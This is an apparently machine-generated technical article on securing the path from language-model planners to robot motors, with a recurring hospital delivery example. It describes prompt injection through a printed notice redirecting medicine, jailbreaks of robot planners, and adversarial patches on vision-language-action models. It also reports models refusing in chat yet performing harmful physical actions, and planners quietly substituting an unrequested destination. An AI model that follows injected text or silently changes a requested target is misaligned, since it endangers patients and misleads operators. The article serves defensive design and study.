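# Securing the path from language model output to robot action

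## How language model output reaches a robot's motors

A large language model is a program that takes text as input and produces text in response. Robot developers increasingly use these models as planners. The model receives a person's instruction and a description of the surroundings, and returns the steps the robot should carry out. Older robots needed a programmer to write those steps ahead of time. With a planner, a nurse can ask for a delivery in ordinary words, and the robot can perform combinations of steps that nobody wrote in advance.

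This flexibility creates a security problem because a planner's wrong answer, unlike a chatbot's, can make the robot move. The error may come from the model itself or from misleading text that someone put where the model would read it. Securing the robot therefore means designing the software between the model and the motors so that the model can propose actions but cannot by itself cause a harmful or unauthorized one.

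*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a case that shows most of the difficulties. An operator asks a hospital robot to carry medicine package P1 from Pharmacy Desk A to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. The mission allows the robot to drive through the public corridor, carry P1 and use its obstacle sensors. It does not allow the robot to enter private offices, record video, carry a different package or deliver to a different station.

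### From the request to a structured command

The operator may type or speak the request. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus, 2026) describes a humanoid system in which a speech recognizer transcribes the operator's voice and passes the transcript to the language model, which can then call the robot's functions.

Perception supplies the rest of the model's input. In *ROSClaw*, Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues (2026) connected four language models to a wheeled robot, a quadruped and a humanoid. Their software either gives the camera image directly to the planner or has a second model turn each frame into a short structured description. This conversion is important for security because a sign on the corridor wall and the operator's request can end up as text in the same input.

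The planner breaks the goal into steps: drive to Pharmacy Desk A, pick up P1, drive to Nurse Station 101, hand P1 over. Each step names a skill, a pre-built robot capability with typed arguments, such as navigate(location). The robot's behavior depends on the model as well as the request. When Cardenas and colleagues gave the same slang phrase for "hurry up" to different models on the same robot, one model made it oscillate rapidly and surge forward, and another made it sway slowly sideways. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defenses, adds that two wordings of one command can lead to different behavior.

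Planners express their steps in forms such as function calls, program code and free text, which a translation stage turns into commands that the robot's software accepts. For driving, these commands often go to the navigation package Nav2. According to Clearpath Robotics' *Nav2 ROS Actions*, a Nav2 driving goal contains a pose (a position and orientation on the map) and a text field for a behavior tree, the scripted logic that governs driving and recovery. The goal has no field for a place name such as "Nurse Station 101", so a program has to look up the station and supply its coordinates instead. A check that runs after translation therefore has to work back from the coordinates to a room. It also has to inspect the behavior tree field, because a correct destination does not determine how the robot will get there.

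Some systems skip these stages. A vision-language-action model maps images and an instruction directly to robot movements, so there is no named skill in between for a program to inspect.

### ROS 2, the software between the programs

A robot runs many programs at once, and middleware carries the messages between them. The most common middleware is ROS 2, the second generation of the Robot Operating System. The ROS 2 documentation calls each participant in this communication a node. Nodes discover one another automatically and exchange messages in three ways.

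A topic is a named channel for continuous data such as laser scans or wheel speeds. Any node can publish on it, and every node that subscribes to it receives the data. The ROS 2 documentation's *Topics* page describes the exchange as anonymous because a subscriber does not generally identify which node sent a message, though it can. Topics can also carry commands, as in the wheeled robot of Cardenas and colleagues, which takes its velocity commands from a topic.

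Services work like function calls. One node sends a request and waits for the reply, so the ROS 2 documentation's *Services* page reserves them for work that finishes quickly. The delivery robot might use one to check whether its medicine compartment is locked.

An action suits a task that takes seconds or minutes, such as driving to Station 101. According to the ROS 2 documentation's *Understanding actions* page, the requesting node sends a goal, receives feedback during the task and a result at the end, and can cancel before then. Once the navigation software accepts the goal, it works out a route, and the controller, the conventional software at the bottom of the chain, turns that route into motor signals many times a second. Sensors report the outcome, and the planner may revise the remaining steps. Misleading text can therefore affect a mission partway through, even if the mission began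 correctly.

### Seconds at the top, milliseconds at the bottom

Cardenas and colleagues put one turn of the language model at 1 to 3 seconds. *Interpretable Robot Control via Structured Behavior Trees and Large Language Models* (2025) lists scenarios in which the model took 2.6, 4.1 and 7.8 seconds to respond, while dispatch, the step that sends the chosen action on for execution, often took a millisecond or less. Planners that also search a memory or process images tend to be slower. *HiMe* (2026) reports a median of about 39 seconds per planning call for a model accessed over the internet and 6 to 7 seconds for two models on local hardware. In *MAESTRO* (2025), the average planning call took 16.1 seconds and the longest took 77.6. These figures will soon be out of date as models and hardware change, but even a severalfold speed-up would leave the model slower than the lower stages.

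The steps between the planner and the controller are faster, each taking a fraction of a second. Describing one camera frame took about 0.4 seconds in *ROSClaw*, and computing an arm or vehicle motion took 0.6 seconds on average in *MAESTRO*. Cardenas and colleagues report that carrying a message takes under a millisecond on a local network and 20 to 100 milliseconds over a remote peer-to-peer link.

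The controller must produce each output by a fixed deadline. *ReactiveBFM* (2026), a control system for humanoids, needs a new output 50 times a second, or every 20 milliseconds. On one onboard computer, a single output took 12.8 milliseconds with optimized software, which leaves about 7 milliseconds for everything else, including any safety check in the same loop. With ordinary software it took 62.7 milliseconds and missed the deadline. Motor loops are faster. TU Delft's *Topics* page, from a robotics course manual, gives wheel velocity as an example of a quantity that software might measure a thousand times a second or more. A loop that responds to every measurement at that rate has a millisecond or less per cycle.

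A 50-hertz controller would issue about 800 outputs during one average planning call in *MAESTRO*. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026), which tested frontier models on direct robot control, also recorded many control steps per call. In the successful attempt at its plant-watering task, 164 calls to the simulator produced 12,536 control steps, or about 76 per call.

These timings limit where a safeguard can sit. A check at dispatch can be thorough, because the planner has already taken seconds, but it happens only once and the corridor changes afterwards. Cardenas and colleagues limited their wheeled robot to 1 meter per second, and at that speed it travels 1 to 3 meters during a single model turn. The planner is therefore poorly suited to stopping the robot when a patient steps out of a doorway. Bajrami and colleagues faced a similar delay when they tested whether models halt a robot after its camera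 disconnects. They had to allow half a second for the round trip to the cloud, whereas a conventional monitor would act immediately.

### Six places where trust changes

*From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) presents a data flow diagram of such a pipeline, showing its programs, its data stores and the flows between them. The robot is a ground vehicle with a wireless link to a nearby edge server. The server gathers sensor data, assembles the prompt and sends it to a language model in the cloud. When the model returns a plan, the server turns it into commands and transmits them to the robot.

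The diagram has two trust boundaries, where the receiving side must check data before relying on it. The first encloses the edge server, including the orchestrator, which dispatches commands. The second encloses the robot with its sensors, onboard computer and controller. Everything else lies outside both: the operator, the cloud model, cameras on the building's walls, external data services and the physical surroundings. At six places, data crosses a boundary or influences data that will cross one.

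| Crossing | What passes during the delivery | Who could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator and edge server | The request for P1, and status reports in return | A malicious or unwitting user; an attacker on the network |
| Edge server and cloud model | The assembled prompt, and the plan in return | An attacker on the network; the model's own output also counts as untrusted |
| Wall camera to edge server | Video of the corridor | Someone who controls the camera or the scene in front of it |
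| External services | Maps, schedules and documents | A malicious or compromised service |
| Edge server and robot | Commands, with status and sensor data in return | An attacker within reach of the wireless link |
| Robot and surroundings | Movement, and whatever the sensors pick up | Someone who alters the scene, or who has physical access to the sensor wiring |

The edge server may query the external services itself, but the cloud model may also query them while it composes the plan. In that case, the exchange does not pass through the edge server.

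Nagaraja and colleagues distinguish six classes of adversary by what each can reach: users, network attackers, external services, perception sources, hardware tamperers and the untrusted model. None starts with privileged access to the system's computers, but they may combine their capabilities. The researchers exclude poisoned training data, tampering with the model before delivery, physical destruction, attackers with the resources of a nation state, and groups of robots. They also assume that the model runs in the cloud. Running it on the robot would remove the network attacks on the prompt but concentrate all the processing on one small computer.

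The paper traces three attack chains that end at the motors. One begins with an operator's text, one with a document from an external service and one with a camera. The camera chain fits the hospital closely. Someone puts up a printed notice, in view of a wall camera, that redirects deliveries to Station 103. Vision software on the edge server describes the scene, including the wording of the notice, and the prompt builder places this description beside the operator's request. The cloud model treats the notice as a change of instructions and returns a plan that ends at Station 103. Because the plan uses a known skill and a known location, the orchestrator dispatches the command, and the robot takes the medicine to the wrong station.

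Nobody stole a password or altered a message in transit. In Chepuri and Srivastava's own version, the robot's onboard camera reads the notice, so the notice enters the system at a different point, but every later step is the same.

Nagaraja and colleagues base each chain on at least one published attack, including jailbreaks that led robots to harmful physical actions, but they built no robot and give no figures for how often the chains occur. In a first measurement of the middle step, Chepuri and Srivastava found that two fairly small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B, followed an injected change of mission in 109 of 240 trials. The trials used no simulator or physical robot, and the two models' results differed sharply, so the figure is better as evidence that planners can be misled than as an estimate for any particular product.

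Nagaraja and colleagues say the chain that starts with an operator's text is weak because no component between the user interface and the robot independently checks the plan. The camera chain in their design has the same gap, but other designs can include such a check. *ROSClaw*, for example, places a validator in front of every function call the model makes.

### Four questions for every command

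A check on a command arriving at the robot should establish separately who sent it, whether it is well formed, whether it is authorized, and whether it is physically safe.

Authentication and authorization are easy to confuse. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, defines authenticating as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorizing as granting access. For a robot, authentication must also establish that nobody altered the message in transit, and authorization must establish that the sender is allowed to have the robot perform that action at that place and time.

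Four versions of the delivery command show how the answers come apart.

| Command | Known sender? | Well formed? | Authorized? | Physically safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unknown program on the network sends the robot to Station 101 along a clear corridor | No | Yes | Undecided | Yes |
| The orchestrator sends a driving goal with no destination | Yes | No | Undecided | Undecided |
| The orchestrator sends the robot to Station 103 along a clear corridor | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
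| The orchestrator sends the robot to Station 101 while a patient lies across the corridor | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The undecided entries occur because some questions depend on the answers to others. A program cannot determine what a sender may do until it has identified the sender, and it cannot evaluate a destination that is missing. A gate is a deterministic program outside the model that must accept an action before the controller receives it. It should treat "undecided" as a refusal.

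Chepuri and Srivastava define the last two questions, safety and authorization, mathematically, and their definitions show why neither can replace the other. Let *s* be the state of the robot and its surroundings, *a* a proposed action, *t* the time and *M* the mission. Safety is a function *S*(*s*, *a*) that equals 1 when the action is safe in that state. An action is authorized when it belongs to Π<sub>M</sub>(*s*, *t*), the set of actions that the mission permits in that state at that time. Because *S* does not depend on *M*, it returns the same value for Station 101 and Station 103 if both routes are equally clear, even with a better collision model. Detecting that a command names the wrong station requires a record of what the operator approved, such as the signed mission token they propose.

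Only the authorization set depends on the clock. The command that was acceptable at 14:29 is no longer authorized at 14:31, although its sender, its format and the corridor are unchanged. Both conditions depend on the state, which a list of forbidden phrases cannot capture. Huang and colleagues give the example of "move forward", which is harmless in open space but may be catastrophic near a cliff or a person.

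ROS 2 in its default configuration addresses only part of the second question. It enforces the type of each field, but according to its documentation, no automated mechanism ensures that a value has the intended meaning. Topics are anonymous, and according to the documentation's *ROS 2 Security* page, the features that could identify senders are off by default. ROS 2 leaves physical safety and authorization for a particular mission to the developer.

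### What "secure by design" means here

A robot of this kind is secure by design when its structure blocks bad proposals before they reach the motors, so its security doesn't depend on the planner making only good ones. Three of Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles for multi-user computers make this definition more precise.

Complete mediation means checking authority for every access to every object. On the robot, every action must pass the gate before it reaches the controller, including retries, recovery maneuvers and commands during startup or maintenance. Bypasses are easy to overlook. Cardenas and colleagues point out that a speed limit on one command channel achieves little if the model can publish on another channel, call an unvetted service or rewrite a parameter. Remembered decisions should also be treated with suspicion. For example, approval at the pharmacy desk at 14:10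 does not cover a restart at 14:40.

Under least privilege, each program and user has only the rights its job requires. The delivery requires driving, carrying and obstacle sensing, so the planner should not be able to start a video recording during this mission. Similarly, a camera node should be able to publish images but not wheel velocities. An attacker who takes it over can then publish false images, which is harmful but easier to contain than direct control of the wheels.

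Under fail-safe defaults, the system refuses any access that nobody has explicitly permitted. The designer lists Station 101 as the allowed destination instead of listing the places the robot must avoid. Saltzer and Schroeder favor this approach because an error in a list of permissions usually blocks something legitimate and somebody complains, while an error in a list of prohibitions lets something through, possibly without anybody noticing.

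This last principle needs some care when applied to robots, because a robot that receives no further commands may still be moving, unlike a file after a refused request. Nagaraja and colleagues warn that a robot without a fail-safe may keep executing its last action indefinitely if its wireless link drops. Stopping can also cause problems if the robot halts in front of a fire door, or if P1 is urgent and the gate is waiting for someone to confirm the station. The default for a robot therefore has to specify a physical state the robot can reach and hold, as well as a refusal.

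## Separating planning from the authority to act

A robot needs a separate gate because its planner does not reliably reject harmful plans. Companies train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but tests since 2024 show that the same model can refuse every harmful request in text and none of them when it controls a robot.

### How often planners refuse

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something it was trained to refuse. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024) introduced RoboPAIR, a program that automatically searches for jailbreaks that also yield commands a robot can run. The researchers tested it on three systems, making five attempts at each of seven harmful actions per system. The actions included hitting a person, blocking an emergency exit and, for a driving model, ignoring a stop sign.

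| System | Attacker's access | Direct requests that succeeded | RoboPAIR attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins, NVIDIA's driving model | Everything, including the model's internal parameters | 5 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Clearpath Jackal, a wheeled robot with a GPT-4o planner | The model, its standing instructions and the system's design, but no control over the conventional software | 1 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
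| Unitree Go2, a robot dog that used GPT-3.5 | Voice commands only | 3 of 35 | 35 of 35 |

The rows do not all measure the same thing, since Dolphins only had to write a dangerous driving plan, while the Go2 had to physically perform the action. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) proposes reporting the two stages separately. Over *N* test tasks, the planning-stage rate is the share in which the plan meets the attacker's goal, and the execution-stage rate is the share in which the final physical state meets it. Dividing the execution-stage rate by the planning-stage rate roughly estimates the share of bad plans that get through to the robot. Better training lowers the planning-stage rate, and a gate can lower the execution-stage rate even when the planning-stage rate stays high.

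The Jackal results also show that a strict command format gives little protection. PAIR, the chatbot attack that RoboPAIR builds on, succeeded in only 5 of 35 attempts on that robot because its outputs often misused the robot's functions. RoboPAIR eliminated this problem by checking whether the output could run.

In *BadRobot* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues assumed an attacker who can only talk to the robot, as any user can. They wrote 277 harmful requests and tried them directly and with three kinds of jailbreak. A GPT-4-turbo planner produced the harmful action for 25 percent of the direct requests and for 65 to 83 percent of those using a jailbreak. On two real robot arms, the jailbreaks succeeded in 68.57 percent of trials on average, compared with 22.85 percent for direct requests.

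The planner's reply had one field for words to the user and another for functions to run. Sometimes the first field contained a refusal while the second contained the harmful action. Because the robot acts on the second field, a gate that treats a refusal in the first as proof that nothing will happen can let the harmful action through.

These planners are now old, and some newer ones do better. *RoboJailBench* (2026) gave five models harmful goals with no attack applied, and they rejected 88 to 98 percent. The average across the market looks worse. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), 72 models planning for a simulated hospital robot complied with an average of 54.4 percent of 270 harmful instructions.

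In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) tested whether controlling a robot changes how often models refuse dangerous requests. They gave seven frontier models the same five tasks and changed only how each model acted. Most of the tasks sound ordinary but are dangerous because of the object involved, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. In simulation, the models refused 73 percent of requests for written instructions, 25 percent when they wrote code for the robot, and 19 percent when they commanded the position of its gripper. Naming the objects for the models did not increase refusals. Six of the models then controlled a physical robot's gripper and refused in 18 percent of 612 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had refused every text request, refused none of its physical trials. In the 174 physical runs of the burner task where a model complied,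 no model mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, although the same models raised these dangers in text.

In *SayDo*, Alt (2026) tested six models on eleven tasks that pair a harmless instruction with a hazard in the scene, such as clearing away a knife when the only free surface is a child's toy box. The share of episodes with an unsafe action rose from 14 percent when the models worked in chat to 47 percent when they controlled a simulated arm. Three open-weight models, which anyone can download, account for the rise. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, went from 2 to 80 percent. The three closed-weight models showed no measurable increase, and the two GPT models among them never exceeded 10 percent. In 73 percent of all unsafe episodes, the model had mentioned the hazard before it went ahead. Models also gave in to an insistent operator about twice as often when controlling the robot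 as in chat.

GPT-6 Astra was one of those two GPT models. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) tested it as a coding agent controlling a robot arm, and it refused nothing, including explicitly harmful instructions. Attacks succeeded in 72 percent of cases at its lowest reasoning setting and 94 percent at its highest. The two studies used different tasks, prompts and control software, and their results do not show which of these differences explains why the refusal rates differed. A designer has to assume that a refusal rate measured in one setup may not hold if any of these changes.

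A separate program that screens the planner's output is an improvement. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested several such guardrails on a GPT-4o planner against five jailbreak attacks. Every guardrail substantially reduced the share of attacks that ended in a hazard, but the best still let through 5.75 percent, and another let through 23.85 percent. How much a screening program can catch depends partly on how the planner expresses its actions.

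### What a bad output can do through each interface

Developers can connect a planner to a robot in four main ways.

| Interface | What the model sends | What a bad output can cause | What a gate can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity commands | Speeds for wheels or joints | Immediate movement, which may continue until another command arrives | Whether the numbers are within limits |
| Generated code | A program | Anything the program's environment permits | Each function call, if the environment offers only approved functions |
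| Skill library | The name of a skill and its arguments | The wrong skill, argument or order, or a harmful combination of permitted skills | The skill, its arguments, its place in the mission and the robot's state |
| Vision-language-action model | Movements computed from images and an instruction | Any movement the robot can make | The instruction beforehand and the limits on movement afterwards |

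A gate can't determine a velocity command's purpose from the command alone. "Forward at half a meter per second" looks the same whether the hospital robot is heading for Station 101 or Station 103. At most, the gate could predict the robot's path over the next second or two and block the command if it would lead to a collision.

Generated code has the opposite problem, because it can express almost anything. A program can loop, wait, combine sensor readings and call functions that the developer forgot were available. Reading it in advance will not reliably reveal everything it will do. It is safer to run the code in an environment that contains only approved robot functions and to send each call through the gate as it occurs. This preserves the convenience of code for the planner, while the gate receives something close to a series of skill calls.

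A skill library gives the gate the most information to check. A planner that can only name entries in a fixed list cannot invent a way to disable the obstacle sensors, but it can still combine harmless entries into a harmful plan. The Go2 offered 24 movement and sensing functions, and *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* reports that the researchers could build all seven of their harmful actions from them. Covert surveillance needed only walking, lying down, taking a picture and describing it. Alt's toy box task is similar, since picking up a knife and putting it on a surface are both legitimate skills. Limiting the planner to listed skills therefore helps with authorization but cannot replace it.

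Sun and colleagues' figures suggest that the choice of interface has little effect on how often the model refuses. The refusal rate was 25 percent with code and 19 percent with either gripper positions or joint angles. The benefit of a skill library is that other software can refuse actions that the planner does not refuse itself.

### An older division of labor

Roboticists separated planning from execution long before language models existed. Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026) trace their design in *Physical Agentic AI* to three-layer architectures, which became the dominant way to organize a robot's software. The top layer plans how to reach the goal, the middle layer sequences the steps, and the bottom layer controls behavior in response to the sensors. In the hospital, the top layer would plan to collect P1 before driving to Station 101. The middle layer would start the drive only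 after the pickup succeeded, and the bottom layer would steer around a trolley.

This arrangement originally served to combine long-term planning with quick reactions. Over time the middle layer grew into what roboticists call a task executive, which dispatches actions, checks their preconditions and handles failures. A security check would naturally go at these steps.

Older executives could assume that every planned step referred to one of the robot's skills, because their planners chose from a closed vocabulary. A step such as pick(red_cup) referred to an existing skill even if the cup was out of reach. A language model may instead return "carefully organize the workspace", which corresponds to no skill, or a real skill that nobody requested. Liu and colleagues therefore make the executive check that a proposed step refers to an existing skill before it checks whether the robot may perform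 it now.

In this design, the planner has no connection to the robots. The gate is a deterministic program called the Robot Orchestrator, the only component that can start a skill. Before each dispatch, it checks that the skill exists on the chosen robot, that the arguments are valid and match the request, that the step is the next one the workflow permits, that the robot is in a suitable state, and that any value produced during the mission has arrived. The planner's prompt and the gate's rules come from the same specification, so they cannot become inconsistent.

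### The same plans with and without a gate

Many systems both give the planner better information and add enforcement, which makes it hard to tell which one prevents accidents. Liu and colleagues separated the two effects by running four versions of one system, all with GPT-5.4 mini.

In their main test, run in the Gazebo simulator, a drone searches for a victim and publishes the position, and a ground robot then drives there. The coordinates are not yet known when the planner writes the plan, so the plan names "victim" as the target and the gate fills in the coordinates at dispatch. The researchers used 20 scenarios, 12 of them normal and 8 with a fault they had introduced. In four of the faulty scenarios a robot was unavailable, in two the requested destination lay outside the permitted area, and in two the drone failed to deliver a usable position.

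| Version | Information given to the planner | Gate | Steps that named a real skill with valid arguments | Steps dispatched despite a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-only | No list of skills | No | 51% | 53% |
| Skill-list | Skills and permitted area | No | 96% | 23% |
| RO-prompt | Skills, permitted area and workflow rules | No | 96% | 23% |
| RO | The same as RO-prompt | Yes | 96% | 0% |

Giving the planner the list of skills, which the researchers call retrieval, nearly doubled the share of steps that the robots could interpret and cut faulty dispatches by more than half. Further information made no difference. The planner in the third version was given every rule that the gate later enforced, but it still sent through as many faulty steps as the planner given only the skills.

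In the third version, the violating step reached the simulated robots in all eight fault scenarios, and six of these steps produced motion. One ground robot, given a destination outside the permitted area, kept driving toward it until the mission's 300-second time limit. The other two steps caused no motion only because the navigation software happened to reject the malformed goals. With the gate, all eight missions ended before the violating step ran, and the gate blocked no normal missions.

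A language model's plans vary from run to run, so the version with the gate might simply have received better ones. The researchers tested this in a second study, in which a humanoid loads objects onto a quadruped that carries them across a room. The planner wrote one plan per scenario, and the researchers ran each plan with and without enforcement. Nine of 35 steps went through despite a fault when enforcement was off, compared with none when it was on.

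In this second study, the gate stopped bad plans from reaching the robots but did not make them less common. In 15 percent of scenarios, both with and without the gate, the planner called for a step that would break a workflow rule, such as sending the quadruped off before the humanoid had loaded it.

### Plausible wrong destinations

Better information also changed the kind of mistake the planner made. One request was to move a red cube to a "rooftop helipad", which was not on the robots' list of locations. Without a list of skills, the planner invented a skill. With the skill list, it chose a real skill but kept the helipad as the destination. With the full set of skills, locations and rules, it chose a real skill and quietly replaced the helipad with a real location, "dropoff".

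The first two mistakes are easy to catch because a program only has to look up a name and find it missing. The third, which Liu and colleagues call retrieval-induced substitution, passes every such lookup. Their gate catches it with a rule against replacing a person or place named in the request with a different one in the plan.

The hospital robot could fail in the same way. Suppose the nurse asks for delivery to Station 110, which opened last week and is not yet on the map. A poorly informed planner returns an error, but a well-informed one may pick Station 101 as the closest match, and the robot then delivers the medicine there. Every skill, argument and location in that plan is valid, so the mistake can be found only by comparing the plan with the record of the approved request, not with the map.

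### How far the result goes

The gate had a rule for each kind of fault in the test, so the zero in the table's last row mainly shows that the rules work as intended and that nothing bypassed them. An attacker would look for something the rules do not cover. In the drone mission, for example, the gate rejects a missing or corrupted position, but based on the paper's description of the checks, a forged position inside the permitted area would probably pass.

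The samples are also small. With 20 scenarios, the 95 percent confidence interval for the zero result extends up to 8 percent, and the interval for catching all eight faults extends down to 68 percent. Both studies used a single, fairly small model. The humanoid study's figures come from software stand-ins for the robots. The researchers ran only two trials on real hardware, one with a direct handover and one with delivery by the quadruped, and draw no statistical conclusions from them.

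Enforcement slows planning and can leave missions unfinished. Planning took 3.0 seconds on average with the gate and 2.2 seconds without it. The gate allows the planner one revised plan, but the researchers had made the eight faulty missions impossible to complete, so the gate stopped them and reported the problem. In a hospital, someone would then have to deliver the medicine another way.

Even so, the comparison of identical plans is good evidence that a planner given a rule will still sometimes break it, and that a program controlling dispatch can prevent the violation if somebody has written the rule down. Liu and colleagues leave open how well this scales when the library of skills grows too large to describe by hand.

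### Authority after a skill has started

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) extends the gate's authority to the whole run of a skill, because conditions can change after dispatch. Its governance layer can allow a request, modify it, deny it or pass it to a person. While the skill is running, the layer can also pause it, stop it, return the robot to an earlier safe state or hand over control. In a room with people, for instance, it would approve a grasp only with reduced force and speed, and would pause the arm if someone came close.

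To support these decisions, each skill has a machine-readable description that lists its starting conditions, required permissions, risk level, permitted environments and how to undo it. The rules can then be adapted to a new environment without changing the planner.

The evaluation used a simulated arm on a mobile base, with 1,000 trials for each combination of method and task. The governance layer intercepted 96.2 percent of unauthorized actions, as did two comparison systems that check plans only before execution. When violations occurred during a skill, the comparison systems detected none of them, so every unsafe run continued. The governance layer detected 61.3 percent and reduced unsafe continuation to 22.2 percent.

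The 61.3 percent rate is little evidence of how real sensors would perform, because it follows almost directly from the detection probabilities the researchers chose. They assigned each environment a probability *s* that its detector would notice a violation, with an average of 0.60. They add that a persistent violation gives the detector further chances. With *k* independent chances, the probability of noticing it is 1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*k*</sup>, or about 94 percent for three chances at *s* = 0.6. Real observations are seldom independent, however. A camera that misses a patient behind a trolley will probably miss her in the next frame too.

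Qin and colleagues also prove that no request can reach the robot without passing their checks, and they found no exception in 240,000 decisions logged in simulation. The proof assumes that the software offers exactly one path to the robot. In ROS 2, any node can publish on a command topic by default, so the developer has to enforce that single path through authentication and isolation. The proof also does not show that the checks decide correctly, and in the same simulation 3.8 percent of unauthorized actions got past them.

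### When no readable command exists

A vision-language-action model names no skill or destination, which leaves such a gate with very little to read.

Several prominent designs from 2025 divide the model into a slower and a faster network. In Figure's Helix and NVIDIA's GR00T N1, a vision-language model interprets the scene and the instruction, then passes an array of numbers to a faster network that produces the movements. The two networks learn the meaning of these numbers in training. Google DeepMind's first Gemini Robotics model ran its large network in the cloud and a smaller one on the robot. Cryptography can verify that such an array arrived unaltered, but a conventional program cannot determine from it how the arm will move. Gemini Robotics 1.5, released later that year, added a separate reasoning model that gives the movement model one written instruction at a time. A gate can read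 those instructions but still cannot determine whether the movements will follow them.

Attackers can disrupt these models through the camera. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) describes a test on a real robot arm controlled by OpenVLA-7B, an openly available model. A printed patch in the camera's view reduced the arm's success rate from 72 to 12 percent on one task and from 58 to 8 percent on another.

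In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), OpenVLA failed every task in a simulated set of manipulation tasks when the attacker had access to the model. Without that access, it failed 86.0 percent of tasks with a simulated patch and 79.3 percent with a physical one. The model also failed 23.5 percent of tasks with no patch and 39.5 percent with an ordinary one, so some of the failures under attack would have happened anyway. Huang and colleagues consider attacks that need full access the least practical, because they usually require an insider or a leak. But if a robot runs a published model without modification, the attacker can download the model.

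In another experiment, a patch made a real Franka arm move to a position the attacker chose and stay there. The arm resumed its task when the researchers removed the patch and stopped again when they put it back. An arm that moves to a permitted position at a permitted speed and stays there violates no physical limit, but a timer that triggers after a few seconds without progress would detect the problem.

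Other work suggests that models besides OpenVLA share this weakness. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) claims a physical attack that works across different model architectures and on real robots. *JailWAM* (2026) extends jailbreak testing to world action models, a related type that also predicts how the scene will change. It counts failed motions separately from catastrophic outcomes. Patch studies often blur this distinction by reporting only failed tasks.

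### The case for end-to-end control

Despite these attacks, a model that goes directly from images to movement has advantages. A skill library contains only the skills someone thought to build, and hospitals are full of objects and situations that nobody anticipated. The narrow interface also discards information. The call pick(P1) does not convey that the package is soft and slipping, whereas a model that receives camera images throughout the grasp can adjust its grip. A skill library does not remove the weakness to misleading images either, because its skills usually depend on cameras too.

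A model's judgment can also improve safety by catching dangers that no rule covers. Alt points out that no specification can list every context in which an ordinary action becomes dangerous. Pouring a clear liquid into a waste beaker is routine in a laboratory, but it is dangerous if the liquid is bleach and the beaker contains acid. A gate that checks only skills and locations would still approve it. The two GPT models in his study called named skills instead of producing movements directly, but they used visual input from the scene and avoided the hazardous action in at least 90 percent of episodes.

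This is a reason to keep the model's judgment as an additional check, but not to give the model the final say, because the same kind of judgment disappeared in other tests. A practical compromise is to treat the vision-language-action model as a single skill inside a larger system. The gate controls whether the model may start, which instruction it receives, where it may act and for how long. Limits on speed and force apply at a lower level, and conventional software takes back control when the time runs out.

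In the hospital delivery, such a model could handle the pickup at the pharmacy desk while ordinary skills handle the rest of the mission. The gate would let the model reach for the shelf for perhaps thirty seconds, with the wheels locked. This does not guarantee that the arm picks up P1 rather than the package beside it. A barcode scanner independent of the model can read the label after the pickup, and the gate can block the drive to Station 101 until the label matches.

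## Authenticating components and messages

A gate protects the motors only if no other program can send them commands. ROS 2 allows other programs to do so by default, and authentication is the first step in preventing it.

"The planner's key" means the cryptographic key held by the program that assembles the language model's prompt and forwards its plan, because the model itself cannot hold a key.

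### From the operator to the controller

| Link | What the receiver must establish | Usual means |
|---|---|---|
| Operator to planner | Which person made the request, and on which device | Staff login, and TLS with certificates on both sides |
| Planner to cloud model | That the reply comes from the chosen provider, and that the customer may use the service | TLS, with a client certificate or an API key |
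| Planner to gate | That the planner sent the proposal | DDS Security, or TLS with certificates on both sides |
| Gate to controller | That the gate sent the command, and sent it just now | DDS Security, or MAVLink signing on drones |

Speech is the hardest input to authenticate because a microphone picks up anyone's voice. The attackers who jailbroke the Unitree Go2 only had to talk to it. If the nurse instead makes the request on a tablet with a staff login, the hospital can trace it to a person.

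Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that protects most web pages, can carry that request to the edge server. The server sends a certificate, a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular name, and proves that it holds the matching private key. Both sides then agree on temporary session keys and use them to encrypt every message and detect changes to it. On the web, usually only the server proves its identity. With mutual TLS the client does too, so the edge server can reject a tablet that the hospital never enrolled.

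TLS stops a network attacker from posing as the cloud model's provider and returning their own plan. Providers commonly identify the customer by an API key, a secret string in each request that works for anyone who copies it. TLS protects each connection separately. Some companies send their requests through an intermediary that forwards them to different models. The company's connection ends at the intermediary, which could change a plan before passing it on.

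Drones often use the MAVLink protocol between the ground station, the onboard computer and the flight controller. Version 2 can sign messages with a 32-byte secret key that both ends share. The sender computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the key, the message and a timestamp, and attaches the first 48 bits. Someone without the key has about a 1 in 280 trillion chance of guessing them. Signing is optional and does not encrypt messages. If the planner and the gate both hold the key, the receiver cannot tell from the signature which of them sent a message, so on a drone only the gate and the operator's ground station should have it.

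### How SROS2 establishes identities

By default, ROS 2 sends messages through the Data Distribution Service (DDS), a general messaging standard with an optional security extension called DDS Security. *SROS2* (Mayoral-Vilches, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the tools that configure this extension for robots. *ROS 2 DDS-Security integration* (Fazzari, 2019) explains that ROS 2 uses the extension's authentication, access control and cryptography but not its logging, so a developer who wants a record of refused connections has to build one.

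Setup begins with a certificate authority, a key pair whose signatures every node on the robot trusts. The robot can run without the authority's private key. According to the ROS 2 documentation's *Understanding the security keystore*, the developer can store that key offline, on another system or on removable media.

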